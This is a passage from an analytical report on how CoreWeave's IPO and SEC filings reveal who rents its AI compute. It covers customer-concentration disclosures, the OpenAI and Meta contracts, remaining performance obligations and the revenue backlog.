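# CoreWeave's IPO filings as public evidence about frontier compute

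## What does securities law make CoreWeave disclose?

CoreWeave is an American cloud company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in chips, operations per second or the electrical power the chips draw. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, calls CoreWeave a "neocloud", a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI. Neoclouds compete with the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud and technology companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, and also sell capacity to some of them.

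Compute is one of the main inputs to advanced AI, but most of the companies that control it publish little about how much they have or who uses it. CoreWeave became an exception when it went public in March 2025. Since then, US securities law has required it to publish accounts, contracts and descriptions of its risks. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees share markets, designed these rules to protect investors, and none of them requires a count of GPUs. But CoreWeave sells little besides compute, so what it must disclose about its large customers is also information about who rents its chips.

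The company was founded in 2017. It was called Atlantic Crypto Corporation until December 2019, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock*, a market-data profile. Its founders used GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people for performing calculations, and later rented the same kind of chip to others. According to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of that year, all of its GPUs come from Nvidia because customers' contracts specify Nvidia chips, and 98% of its revenue comes from customers who have committed to buy capacity in advance. Its customers include Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

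### From confidential draft to quarterly reports

CoreWeave submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC on 16 December 2024, so SEC staff could read it and send comments before investors or competitors saw it. US law gives "emerging growth companies" lighter disclosure duties, but a company loses that status at the end of any year in which its revenue reaches $1.235 billion. CoreWeave's revenue was about $1.9 billion in 2024, so it lost the status two weeks after submitting the draft. Because it had already submitted the draft, it could keep the lighter treatment through its listing, and CoreWeave stated on the cover of its *Prospectus* that it had used some of these concessions.

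The public registration statement, known as an S-1, followed in early March 2025, and the final version for buyers, the prospectus, came out on 27 March. The offering was 37.5 million shares at $40 each, or $1.5 billion in total. CoreWeave sold 36.59 million of them and existing shareholders sold the rest. Because some shares carry ten votes, the three co-founders kept about 79.9% of the voting power. Outside buyers therefore got very little control over the company, which made them more dependent on its disclosures.

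SEC staff check whether a company has addressed the required subjects and whether its explanations make sense, but they do not verify its claims or visit its data centers. CoreWeave had to state on the prospectus cover that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and claiming otherwise is a crime.

A listed company then reports on a fixed cycle. It files a 10-K after each financial year, a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters, and an 8-K when a significant event occurs, usually within four business days. Equibles' *CoreWeave, Inc. · Documents* shows that in 2026 the company filed its 10-K on 2 March and its 10-Qs on 8 May, 12 August and 12 November. The quarterly figures are therefore about six weeks old when they appear, and the balance-sheet items describe only the last day of the period. The list also includes an 8-K of 22 September on a sale of $4.2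 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares.

### Materiality and the required items

Much of what goes into these documents depends on materiality. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that might not happen, the Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A contract that would double a company's revenue can therefore be material while the parties are still negotiating it.

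A company must disclose what the SEC's rules and accounting standards specifically require, plus any other material facts needed to keep those disclosures from being misleading. It may often stay silent about other facts, even if they are material. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission, unlike a half-truth, does not support a claim under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

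CoreWeave has a good case that it can meet its duty to disclose material information by reporting dollar figures for its GPUs, without saying how many it has. The number is arguably material, since property and equipment, the category that includes the chips, was $36.4 billion at 31 March 2026, about two thirds of CoreWeave's total assets. But investors mainly want to know what the chips cost, how fast they lose value and what they earn, all of which can be reported in dollars. The figures that tell outsiders most about compute come from three narrower requirements.

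Accounting standards require a public company to disclose the amount of revenue from each customer that accounts for 10% or more of its total, counting companies under common control as one customer. The company does not have to name these customers. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had two such customers, "Customer A" with 45% of revenue and "Customer B" with 20%.

The standards also require a company to report its remaining performance obligations (RPO), roughly the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, and when it expects to earn that revenue. CoreWeave reported RPO of $98.8 billion at 31 March 2026. It expected to recognize 36% of that within two years, 39% in the two years after, and the remainder by the end of the seventh year. For a company that rents out GPUs, this is an unusually long view of future capacity, although it is measured in dollars.

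The third requirement is that a company file any contract on which its business substantially depends, such as one to sell the major part of its services. The contract becomes an exhibit to the company's reports, though the company may black out certain terms. SEC rules exempt most other contracts made in the ordinary course of business, and a cloud company's sales contracts would normally be exempt. A neocloud with a few very large customers can hardly avoid filing some of them, but a hyperscaler with millions of customers will rarely have to.

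### Why Microsoft is also "Customer A"

CoreWeave named Microsoft as its largest customer, with 62% of 2024 revenue, in the risk factors of its 2025 prospectus. The notes to the accounts in the same prospectus identify the customer behind that 62% only as "Customer A".

The two passages differ because they follow different rules. The notes follow the accounting standard, which lets a company withhold the customer's name. The risk factors follow SEC rules that require a company to explain the material risks of an investment. Separate rules on describing the business cover material dependence on particular customers. When one customer supplies 62% of revenue, an investor needs to know whether that customer is Microsoft or a start-up that may run out of money, and the company would struggle to explain the risk honestly without the name.

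Until 2020, the SEC required a company to name any customer that provided 10% or more of its revenue if losing that customer would materially harm the company. The SEC then replaced this rule with a general requirement to describe material dependence on customers. Whether a company names a customer now depends far more on its own judgment of what its investors need to know.

In its risk factors for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave stated that its top two customers supplied about 65% of revenue but did not name them. The same passage names OpenAI and Meta, but as customers that the company expects to be significant in future periods. CoreWeave also warns that the letters it uses in place of customer names may stand for different customers from one report to the next. Readers have to infer which customer the 45% refers to.

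Sometimes the inference is easy. The notes to the same accounts describe a "strategic customer" that signed a commercial agreement in March 2025 and received 9 million CoreWeave shares, worth $350 million at the listing price. *Primary documents*, an online wiki about the company, quotes a passage from the 10-K for 2025 in which CoreWeave dates its agreement with OpenAI to March 2025 and values it at up to $11.9 billion, so the strategic customer is OpenAI. CoreWeave named OpenAI there because the passage was about the risk of non-payment, and OpenAI is a private company that publishes no accounts from which shareholders could judge its credit.

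### Audit, liability and predictions

An independent auditor examines the yearly accounts, including the notes that disclose RPO and the customers that account for at least 10% of revenue. The quarterly accounts get only a review, which consists mostly of inquiries and comparisons. The audit covers nothing outside the accounts, although the auditor must read the rest of the annual report and object if it conflicts with them. So the audit covered the prospectus's 62% figure for Customer A, but not the naming of Microsoft. The only support for the name was CoreWeave's own statement and its legal liability if that statement was false.

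Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to an investor. For a loss-making company, a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 0.5 to 1% of revenue, which would be about $26 million to $51 million on CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of $5.13 billion. At $30,000 per chip, a rough price for Nvidia's H100, that is about 850 to 1,700 GPUs. An error of that size is small relative to a fleet worth tens of billions of dollars, and converting dollars into chips adds more uncertainty to an estimate of the fleet's size.

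The threat of lawsuits also gives companies reason to be careful, most of all in a registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's anti-fraud rule, which requires them to prove intent or recklessness. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 adds liability for false statements in documents that a company "files". When CoreWeave (2026) attached its results for 2025 to an 8-K on 26 February, it specified that the release did not count as filed for the purposes of Section 18. CoreWeave submitted its 10-K, which did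 count as filed, four days later.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if meaningful warnings accompany it, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This is why CoreWeave's reports open with pages of cautions. The shield does not cover initial public offerings, so it did not protect CoreWeave's forecasts in March 2025, but it has covered the company's forecasts since then. It also does not cover statements within financial statements. The protection is therefore less clear for the expected timing of CoreWeave's RPO, which the company lists among its forward-looking statements but also reports in the notes to its financial statements. The shield applies more clearly to the plan in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* to reach more than 8 gigawatts of active power by 2030. If CoreWeave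 falls short, shareholders will have little basis to sue unless they can show that management knew at the time that the statement was false.

Investors have already sued CoreWeave over data center delays. BFA Law, a firm that represents shareholders, publicized the class action and gave investors until 13 March 2026 to apply to lead it. By the firm's account, CoreWeave's shares fell from $72.35 to $69.50 on 16 December 2025, after news that Core Scientific, a data center developer, had been flagging delays for months. These are allegations, and the firm is recruiting clients. In its report for the following quarter, CoreWeave stated that it was not party to any litigation that it expected to do it material harm. Even so, the suit shows that careless statements about when a data center will open could cost CoreWeave money, and opening dates are among the more useful things an outside observer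 of compute can learn.

### The weaknesses in CoreWeave's financial controls

CoreWeave has reported three "material weaknesses", which are flaws in a company's internal checks serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that it will miss a material error in its accounts. It lacked effective controls over the computer systems that support its financial reporting. It did not sufficiently separate duties, so one person could hold tasks that should be split between people as a check. It also had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations. The company attributes these weaknesses to its rapid growth and its years as a private company.

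All three material weaknesses were unresolved at the end of 2025. *Primary documents* quotes, under the heading of material weaknesses, the start of the chief executive's and chief financial officer's conclusion on disclosure controls from that year's 10-K. The weaknesses were still open at 31 March 2026, and the two officers again concluded that the disclosure controls were not effective. CoreWeave added that the deficiencies had not led to a material misstatement. It has hired staff and consultants and believes it is making progress, but it will not consider a weakness fixed until new controls have run long enough to be tested.

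No outside auditor had yet reported on these controls when CoreWeave filed its 10-K for 2025. On the filing's cover, CoreWeave left the box for an auditor's attestation blank and classed itself as a "non-accelerated filer", a category made up mostly of small companies, although investors unconnected with the company held shares worth about $39.6 billion in June 2025. SEC rules exempt a newly listed company from the attestation in its first annual report, whatever its size. Under the rules in force when CoreWeave listed, the first attestation would come with the report for 2026, due in early 2027.

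How much this should worry a reader depends on the figure. Only an enormous error could make a customer that provides 45% of revenue look minor, and customers that large keep their own records of what they pay. RPO is more vulnerable to error because CoreWeave's staff must read long contracts correctly and estimate the effect of late deliveries and service credits. A finance department that is short of expertise is more likely to get this work wrong.

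### Audited figures and CoreWeave's own measures

Some of the most quoted numbers about CoreWeave are the company's own metrics rather than figures from its accounts. The main example is "revenue backlog", which CoreWeave (2026), in its second-quarter earnings release, defines as RPO plus other revenue the company estimates it will earn under committed contracts. Another is active power, the electricity now reaching its data centers. The SEC advised companies in 2020 to define such metrics clearly and to disclose changes in how they calculate them, but each company still chooses its own definitions.

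| Figure | Reported value | Source of the definition | Auditor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.13 billion in 2025 | Accounting standards | Yearly audit, quarterly review |
| Customers with 10% or more of revenue | 45% and 20%, first quarter of 2026 | Accounting standards | Yearly audit, quarterly review |
| RPO | $98.8 billion, 31 March 2026 | Accounting standards | Yearly audit, quarterly review |
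| Revenue backlog | $132.5 billion, 30 September 2026 | CoreWeave | Outside the audit |
| Active power | More than 850 megawatts, end of 2025 | CoreWeave | Outside the audit |

CoreWeave's figures depend on how it defines its terms. The shareholder letter that opens its annual report counts 43 data centers, but the prospectus glossary defines a data center as all or part of a facility, leased or owned, that is receiving active power, so there may not be 43 separate buildings. The letter also states that no customer made up more than 35% of revenue backlog, down from 85% a year earlier. In the following quarter, one customer supplied 45% of revenue. Both statements can be true because backlog counts future sales, while revenue counts capacity already delivered. The 45% is therefore the better guide to who was using CoreWeave's GPUs in early 2026.

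## Who pays for CoreWeave's capacity?

Microsoft paid for most of CoreWeave's capacity in 2024 and 2025. Its share of revenue was 35% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2025, according to the extracts in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, a wiki page that quotes the 10-K for 2025. Total revenue in those years was $229 million, $1.9 billion and $5.13 billion, so Microsoft accounted for about $80 million, $1.2 billion and $3.4 billion. Revenue from other customers more than doubled, from about $730 million in 2024 to $1.7 billion in 2025, but Microsoft's grew faster.

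The notes to the accounts identify the second-largest customer of 2024 only as "Customer B". It accounted for 15% of that year's revenue, or about $290 million, after accounting for 17% of a much smaller total in 2023. The table does not list it for 2025, because no customer except Microsoft reached 10% of revenue. Ten percent of 2025 revenue was $513 million, so Customer B could have increased its spending by 75% and still not been listed.

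### The fall in Microsoft's share in 2026

CoreWeave's 10-Qs for 2026 show a quick change in the shares of revenue from its two largest customers. The table gives the shares CoreWeave reported, with dollar amounts calculated from total revenue. The customer letters can change, so Customer B in 2026 may not be the same company as Customer B in 2024.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Customer A | Customer B |
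|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $982 million | 72%, about $707 million | Under 10% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1,365 million | 67%, about $915 million | Under 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $2,078 million | 45%, about $935 million | 20%, about $416 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2,575 million | 36%, about $927 million | 26%, about $670 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $3,661 million | 24%, about $879 million | 30%, about $1,098 million |

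The figures for the last two quarters come from Sean (2026), *Customer Concentration, Explained*, an article for investors that reproduces CoreWeave's customer tables. Sean warns against reading the table as one buyer's share falling from 67% to 24%, because the same letter may stand for different customers in different reports. That is a fair warning about any single report, but the reports together give enough information to test it.

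Customer A in early 2026 was Microsoft. CoreWeave's 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 states that Customer A owed 68% of its receivables at the end of 2025. The 10-K gives the same 68% for the customer that supplied 67% of 2025 revenue, which CoreWeave named as Microsoft. The nine-month figures show that each letter referred to the same customer through the third quarter. Customer A's three quarterly amounts add up to $2.74 billion, or 33% of nine-month revenue, which matches the share CoreWeave reported for Customer A. If CoreWeave had swapped the two letters in the third quarter, the nine-month shares would have been about 36% and 24%, instead of the reported 33% and 26%.

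Microsoft's spending has stayed close to $0.9 billion a quarter since the middle of 2025, as one would expect from a customer paying fixed amounts under long contracts. Its share of CoreWeave's revenue fell because other customers' spending grew. By the third quarter of 2026, Customer B was paying more than Microsoft.

The remaining 46% of revenue in that quarter, about $1.7 billion, must have come from at least five customers, each below the 10% threshold. Together they supplied more than half of the growth over the previous year. Most were probably not new, since CoreWeave attributed about 90% of that growth to existing customers. The accounts give no individual figures for them. The rule that revealed Microsoft's share is less informative about who rents the chips as CoreWeave becomes less dependent on one buyer. The threshold also rises with revenue, from $23 million for the whole of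 2023 to $366 million for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company could now spend well over $1 billion a year with CoreWeave and not appear in the customer table, even as an unnamed customer.

A customer's share of revenue also only roughly indicates its share of the GPUs, because customers pay different prices. According to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026), CoreWeave's managers told investors that prices rose about 25% across its products in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter. Microsoft signed its general agreement with CoreWeave in February 2023. If Microsoft still pays older, lower prices on its orders, its 24% of revenue would correspond to more than 24% of the computing power.

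### Money owed and future sales

CoreWeave also reports which customers owe it the most. These receivables, or unpaid invoices, can differ widely from revenue. At the end of 2025, Microsoft accounted for 68% of receivables, or about $2.2 billion. That is more than three months of service could explain, since CoreWeave's revenue from all customers in the last quarter of 2025 was only about $1.6 billion.

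This is probably because CoreWeave invoices some customers before it delivers. It can record an advance invoice as money owed as soon as payment is due, but it records the revenue only as it supplies the capacity. Late payment would look the same in the accounts, but Microsoft's balance fell to about $830 million by 31 March 2026, so any delay was temporary.

In the same report, another customer, "Customer C", owed 22% of receivables on 31 March 2026, about $470 million, but supplied less than 10% of the quarter's revenue, or less than $208 million. In the next quarter, CoreWeave listed a Customer C with 10% of revenue. If both labels referred to the same company, the large amount owed was an early sign that the customer's capacity was about to come into use, three months before the customer appeared in the revenue figures.

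Advance billing makes it hard to say how much cash customers have paid. An unpaid advance invoice increases both deferred revenue and receivables. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's deferred revenue rose by $2.1 billion, which Global Data Center Hub describes as cash that customers paid before CoreWeave delivered the service. Receivables rose by $1.7 billion in the same quarter, so some of the $2.1 billion may have been bills that customers had yet to pay. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said he expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

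The third measure is backlog. The largest customer's share of it fell from 85% to no more than 35% during 2025, while Microsoft's share of revenue rose from 62% to 67%. Both could happen because the backlog grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion, according to CoreWeave's shareholder letter. An 85% share of the first figure is about $12.8 billion, and almost all of it was probably Microsoft's, since OpenAI and Meta had not yet signed their large contracts. If Microsoft had ordered nothing more in 2025 and used up $3.4 billion of its commitment, it would have ended the year with about $9.4 billion, or 14% of the new total.

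On that assumption, the customer with up to 35% at the end of the year was someone else, most likely OpenAI. "Largest customer" would then refer to Microsoft in the first half of CoreWeave's comparison and OpenAI in the second. The new contracts produced little revenue in 2025 because CoreWeave still had to install most of the capacity, so Microsoft remained the dominant source of revenue while its share of future business shrank.

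The broader backlog exposes lenders to more credit risk. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, while OpenAI is a private company whose ability to pay depends partly on raising money from investors. Alpha Spread, a website that summarizes companies' calls with investors, reports that more than 60% of the backlog in the third quarter of 2025 came from investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Less than 40% therefore came from customers with weaker ratings or none.

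### The OpenAI contracts

CoreWeave has announced three commitments from OpenAI. In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. It agreed to pay up to another $4 billion through April 2029 in May 2025, and up to another $6.5 billion through May 2031 in September 2025. The total is $22.4 billion, the figure CoreWeave gave when it announced the third commitment. These amounts are maximums because OpenAI will pay less if CoreWeave fails to deliver all the capacity on time.

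The 10-K is harder to follow. Its exhibit list has two master services agreements with OpenAI, dated 7 March and 8 May 2025, rather than three. CoreWeave links the $6.5 billion to the May agreement in the risk factor on customer concentration, and the $11.9 billion to the March agreement in a passage on the risk of non-payment. A reader who relied on these two passages would date the $6.5 billion four months too early, miss the $4 billion and get a total of $18.4 billion.

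CoreWeave signs a master services agreement that sets the general terms with a customer, and separate order forms specify what the customer buys. OpenAI seems to have placed the $6.5 billion order in September under the agreement it had signed in May. The $4 billion was probably the first order under that agreement. It cannot be part of the $6.5 billion, because CoreWeave's total of $22.4 billion counts both.

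OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave shares in March 2025 in return for signing its first contract. The shares amounted to a discount of about 3% on that contract and made one of CoreWeave's largest future customers a shareholder.

Any later OpenAI orders would be hard to pick out from the totals. CoreWeave reported more than $25 billion of net new commitments signed early in the third quarter of 2026, in a footnote to its second-quarter results, but did not divide the sum among customers. The same release names Caterpillar, Grammarly and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, among the users of its cloud, but gives no amounts for them. The customer table in the accounts lists amounts without naming the customers.

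### Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic

Meta signed its master services agreement with CoreWeave in December 2023. It placed its first very large order in September 2025, committing to pay up to $14.2 billion through December 2031. In April 2026, CoreWeave announced another Meta order, worth about $21 billion and running to December 2032. Together, the two orders are worth more than the three OpenAI commitments, although much of the money will arrive later.

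| Customer | Announced | Amount | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Up to $11.9 billion | October 2030 |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Up to $4 billion | April 2029 |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | $6.3 billion, for capacity left unsold | April 2032 |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Up to $6.5 billion | May 2031 |
| Meta | September 2025 | Up to $14.2 billion | December 2031 |
| Meta | April 2026 | About $21 billion | December 2032 |
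| Anthropic | April 2026 | Not published | Not published |

These dates and amounts help identify Customer B, which paid about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spread evenly over their terms, the three OpenAI commitments average roughly $1.1 billion a quarter, and Meta's September 2025 order averages a little under $0.6 billion. OpenAI is therefore the better guess, but it is uncertain because CoreWeave delivers capacity in stages, which keeps early payments below the average, and because Meta may have other orders of unknown size under its 2023 agreement.

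Unlike the other customers, Nvidia has committed to buy only the capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell to its own customers, up to an initial value of $6.3 billion. If CoreWeave can rent out everything, Nvidia owes little or nothing, and Gerut reported in August 2026 that Intrator described capacity as sold out. Adding the $6.3 billion to the OpenAI and Meta commitments would therefore count some of the same capacity twice. CoreWeave's accounts appear to allow for this, because the company subtracts an estimate for committed capacity that it has the right to resell when it calculates RPO.

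Nvidia makes all of CoreWeave's GPUs and guarantees part of the demand for them. It also bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in January 2026, at $87.20 each. Nvidia has reason to support CoreWeave even when nobody else wants the capacity, so its guarantee is weaker evidence of demand for compute than an order from a company that intends to train models.

Anthropic signed a multi-year agreement with CoreWeave in April 2026. The companies announced that CoreWeave would supply capacity for Anthropic's Claude models, but did not publish the price, the number of chips or an end date.

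The customer table still puts an upper limit on Anthropic's payments. Customer A is Microsoft. Customer B is very unlikely to be Anthropic, because it already supplied 20% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, before the Anthropic agreement. No other customer reached 10% in the third quarter, so Anthropic's direct payments that quarter were probably below $366 million. The actual amount could be much lower, and this limit doesn't show how much capacity Anthropic has reserved for later years.

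### Who uses what Microsoft pays for

These figures all describe the company that signs the contract and receives the bill, which may not be the company that runs its models on the chips. The company running the models matters more to anyone trying to track a particular AI developer's compute.

Microsoft is the most important case. CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave to ensure OpenAI had enough computing power. The timing of OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave supports the report. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so OpenAI would normally have obtained outside capacity through Microsoft before then. OpenAI signed with CoreWeave less than two months after Microsoft gave up that exclusivity.

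Semafor reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional CoreWeave capacity and that OpenAI had taken it up instead. The amount closely matches OpenAI's $11.9 billion contract. If the report is right, OpenAI may have contracted in its own name for capacity it was originally going to use through Microsoft. CoreWeave's accounts would show OpenAI as a major new customer, even if it had been the main user all along.

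None of this shows how much of Microsoft's capacity served OpenAI. Microsoft also trains its own models, runs AI features in its office software and sells computing to thousands of other businesses through Azure, its cloud service. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, so some of the capacity Microsoft rents could now serve OpenAI's main competitor.

Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and OpenAI may have used almost none of the capacity Microsoft paid for, or nearly all of it. The uncertainty is still large in 2026. If Customer B is OpenAI, OpenAI's direct payments made up 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter. If Microsoft also used all of its CoreWeave capacity for OpenAI, capacity for OpenAI accounted for 54% of revenue.

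CoreWeave's filings cannot narrow this range, because the accounting rules are based on contracts, not on who uses the capacity. The 10% rule combines companies only when they are under common control, and Microsoft does not control OpenAI. Revenue doesn't reflect use either, because most of CoreWeave's contracts are take-or-pay. The customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it runs anything, and CoreWeave spreads the revenue evenly over the contract period. Microsoft could move a cluster from OpenAI's work to its own, or leave it idle, without changing CoreWeave's reported revenue.

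Google, like Microsoft, may be an intermediary between CoreWeave and OpenAI. Reuters reported in June 2025 that CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud business, which would resell it to OpenAI. Google would then be the customer in CoreWeave's accounts, and its payments could remain below the 10% threshold. OpenAI could therefore be renting CoreWeave's chips directly, through Microsoft and through Google.

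CoreWeave states in its shareholder letter for 2025 that nine of the ten leading model providers "rely on" its cloud. It does not name the nine, and the count could reasonably include developers that reach CoreWeave's chips through Microsoft. The claim suggests that CoreWeave matters to most of the leading developers, but it does not show how much of the capacity each one uses.

CoreWeave itself may not fully know who uses this capacity. A cloud company that rents out whole servers can monitor their power use and faults without knowing whose model is running on them. When the tenant is another cloud company, the tenant is more likely to have the records that link a server to its final user. An investigator would probably have to ask Microsoft or OpenAI how much of this capacity OpenAI used in 2024.

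## What does the contract backlog measure?

Revenue measures what customers are paying for capacity now. CoreWeave also publishes two figures for what customers have agreed to pay in later years, remaining performance obligations (RPO) and revenue backlog. It has yet to build much of the capacity these contracts cover.

RPO, the contracted revenue that CoreWeave has not yet earned, is the narrower figure. According to the notes to the 2025 accounts, CoreWeave calculates it by taking the contract price and subtracting its estimates of service credits it may owe, revenue it may lose to late delivery, and committed capacity it has the right to resell. The note on RPO gives only the total after these deductions, so readers cannot tell how much delay the figure allows for.

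Revenue backlog is the sum of remaining performance obligations and CoreWeave's estimate of other revenue from committed contracts. In its results release for 2025, CoreWeave (2026) made both parts subject to "delivery and availability of service requirements". This revenue therefore depends on data centers opening and working, and on customers honoring their contracts.

At the end of 2025, RPO was $60.7 billion and backlog was $66.8 billion. CoreWeave did not itemize the $6.1 billion difference, which was about 9% of the backlog. Three months later, RPO was $98.8 billion and backlog was $99.4 billion, a difference of only $0.6 billion. RPO had grown by $38.1 billion and backlog by $32.6 billion. The simplest explanation is that about $5.5 billion already in the backlog came to qualify as RPO. If so, using RPO growth alone to measure new orders in that quarter would overstate them by that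 amount.

### How the backlog grew

CoreWeave's remaining performance obligations (RPO) were $9.9 billion at the end of 2023 and $15.1 billion at the end of 2024, when its backlog was about the same size. The backlog was $55.6 billion by 30 September 2025, almost double the figure three months earlier. CoreWeave put RPO at $50 billion on its investor call for that quarter. Gerut reported a backlog of $104 billion for June 2026, and Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, gave $132.5 billion for the end of September.

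The rise in backlog over a quarter understates new orders, because backlog falls as CoreWeave earns revenue from existing contracts. Adding the quarter's revenue to the rise gives a rough figure for new orders.

| Date | Revenue backlog | Revenue in the quarter | Implied new commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $55.6 billion | $1.4 billion | About $27 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $66.8 billion | $1.6 billion | About $13 billion |
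| 31 March 2026 | $99.4 billion | $2.1 billion | About $35 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | About $104 billion | $2.6 billion | About $7 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $132.5 billion | $3.7 billion | About $32 billion |

The last column is net of any cancellations or downward revisions. It also includes revenue from customers who pay by the hour and were never in the backlog, which is about 2% of the total.

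These amounts can help date a contract. CoreWeave announced Meta's order of about $21 billion in April 2026, but it added only about $7 billion of commitments in the second quarter. Unless it removed a similar sum from the backlog that quarter, it had already counted the Meta order by the end of March.

Additions to the backlog are uneven because a few customers place very large orders. CoreWeave warned in its 10-K that RPO would grow in steps and might sometimes decline. A single weak or strong quarter, such as the weak second quarter of 2026, is therefore poor evidence that demand for compute is falling or accelerating.

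### The yearly revenue in the timetable

CoreWeave's accounts divide RPO into three periods by when the company expects to earn it. In the 10-K for 2025, it expected to earn 43% in the first 24 months, 38% in the next 24, and the rest between months 49 and 84. The table converts these percentages, and those CoreWeave published three months later, into dollars.

| RPO at | Period | Share | Amount | Average per year |
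|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 2026 and 2027 | 43% | $26.1 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | 2028 and 2029 | 38% | $23.1 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | 2030 to 2032 | 19% | $11.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | April 2026 to March 2028 | 36% | $35.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | April 2028 to March 2030 | 39% | $38.5 billion | $19.3 billion |
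| 31 March 2026 | April 2030 to March 2033 | 25% | $24.7 billion | $8.2 billion |

The amounts fall in the last period because existing contracts expire, not because CoreWeave expects its business to shrink. It will presumably sign new contracts before then.

The December timetable implied a large expansion. CoreWeave's revenue was $5.13 billion in 2025, and the contracts it already had would bring in an average of $13.1 billion a year over the next two years. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026, which looks close to that average.

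But revenue was rising quickly during 2026, so the yearly average understates the rate at the end of the year. CoreWeave earned $8.3 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $4.7 billion to $5 billion for the fourth quarter, an annual rate of almost $20 billion. If all of the 2026 revenue had come from the RPO of December 2025, only about $13 billion of the first 24 months' revenue would remain for 2027, and revenue would have to fall by about a third from its rate at the end of 2026. CoreWeave must have earned some of its 2026 revenue outside that RPO, most likely from contracts it signed during the year.

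The March timetable fits CoreWeave's forecasts better. Subtracting the revenue CoreWeave earned or forecast for the rest of 2026 leaves about $24.5 billion for the five quarters to March 2028, or $4.9 billion a quarter, which is about the rate it expected to reach by the end of 2026. The timetable is best read as an estimate of what existing contracts will pay if CoreWeave delivers on time. It goes out of date quickly when the company is signing tens of billions of dollars in new contracts.

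About three quarters of the increase in RPO between the two timetables is scheduled for more than two years ahead. Most of the contract value added in that record quarter was therefore for compute that customers would use from 2028 onwards. The timetables use 24-month periods, which are too long to show exactly when a particular cluster will open.

### Why OpenAI's $11.9 billion became $11.55 billion

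In its prospectus, CoreWeave counted up to $11.55 billion of future revenue from its March 2025 contract with OpenAI, although OpenAI had agreed to pay up to $11.9 billion. The $350 million difference equals the value of the shares that CoreWeave issued to OpenAI in connection with the deal.

The amounts match because a company that gives a customer something of value to win its business normally has to account for it as a price cut. According to its 10-K, CoreWeave records the upfront payment as an asset, then gradually subtracts it from revenue as it provides the service. Spread over the five and a half years to October 2030, the $350 million would reduce reported revenue by a little over $60 million a year. The shares account for the whole difference, within the rounding of the $11.9 billion figure.

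$11.9 billion is the better starting point for estimating compute. It is the maximum price of the capacity, and the shares did not reduce the number of GPUs that CoreWeave had to supply.

The accounting value of the shares can also differ greatly from their value to OpenAI. The complaint in *Masaitis v. CoreWeave, Inc* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit, gives the highest share price as $183.58, on 20 June 2025. At that price the shares were worth about $1.6 billion, or 13% of the contract. The deduction from revenue did not grow with the share price, because accounting rules fix the value of such shares when the company grants them.

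Prepayments can have the opposite effect. If a customer pays more than a year before it receives the service, CoreWeave may have to treat the payment partly as a loan from the customer. It then records interest expense and a matching amount of extra revenue, so revenue can exceed the cash the customer pays. Both adjustments are too small to change the overall picture, but they make RPO differ from the sum of customers' future payments.

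### From dollars to future compute

The size of the backlog is good evidence that CoreWeave has to run much more capacity than it has now. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would need nine years to earn $132.5 billion. But the average length of its contracts, weighted by value, was only about five years at the end of 2025, up from four a year earlier.

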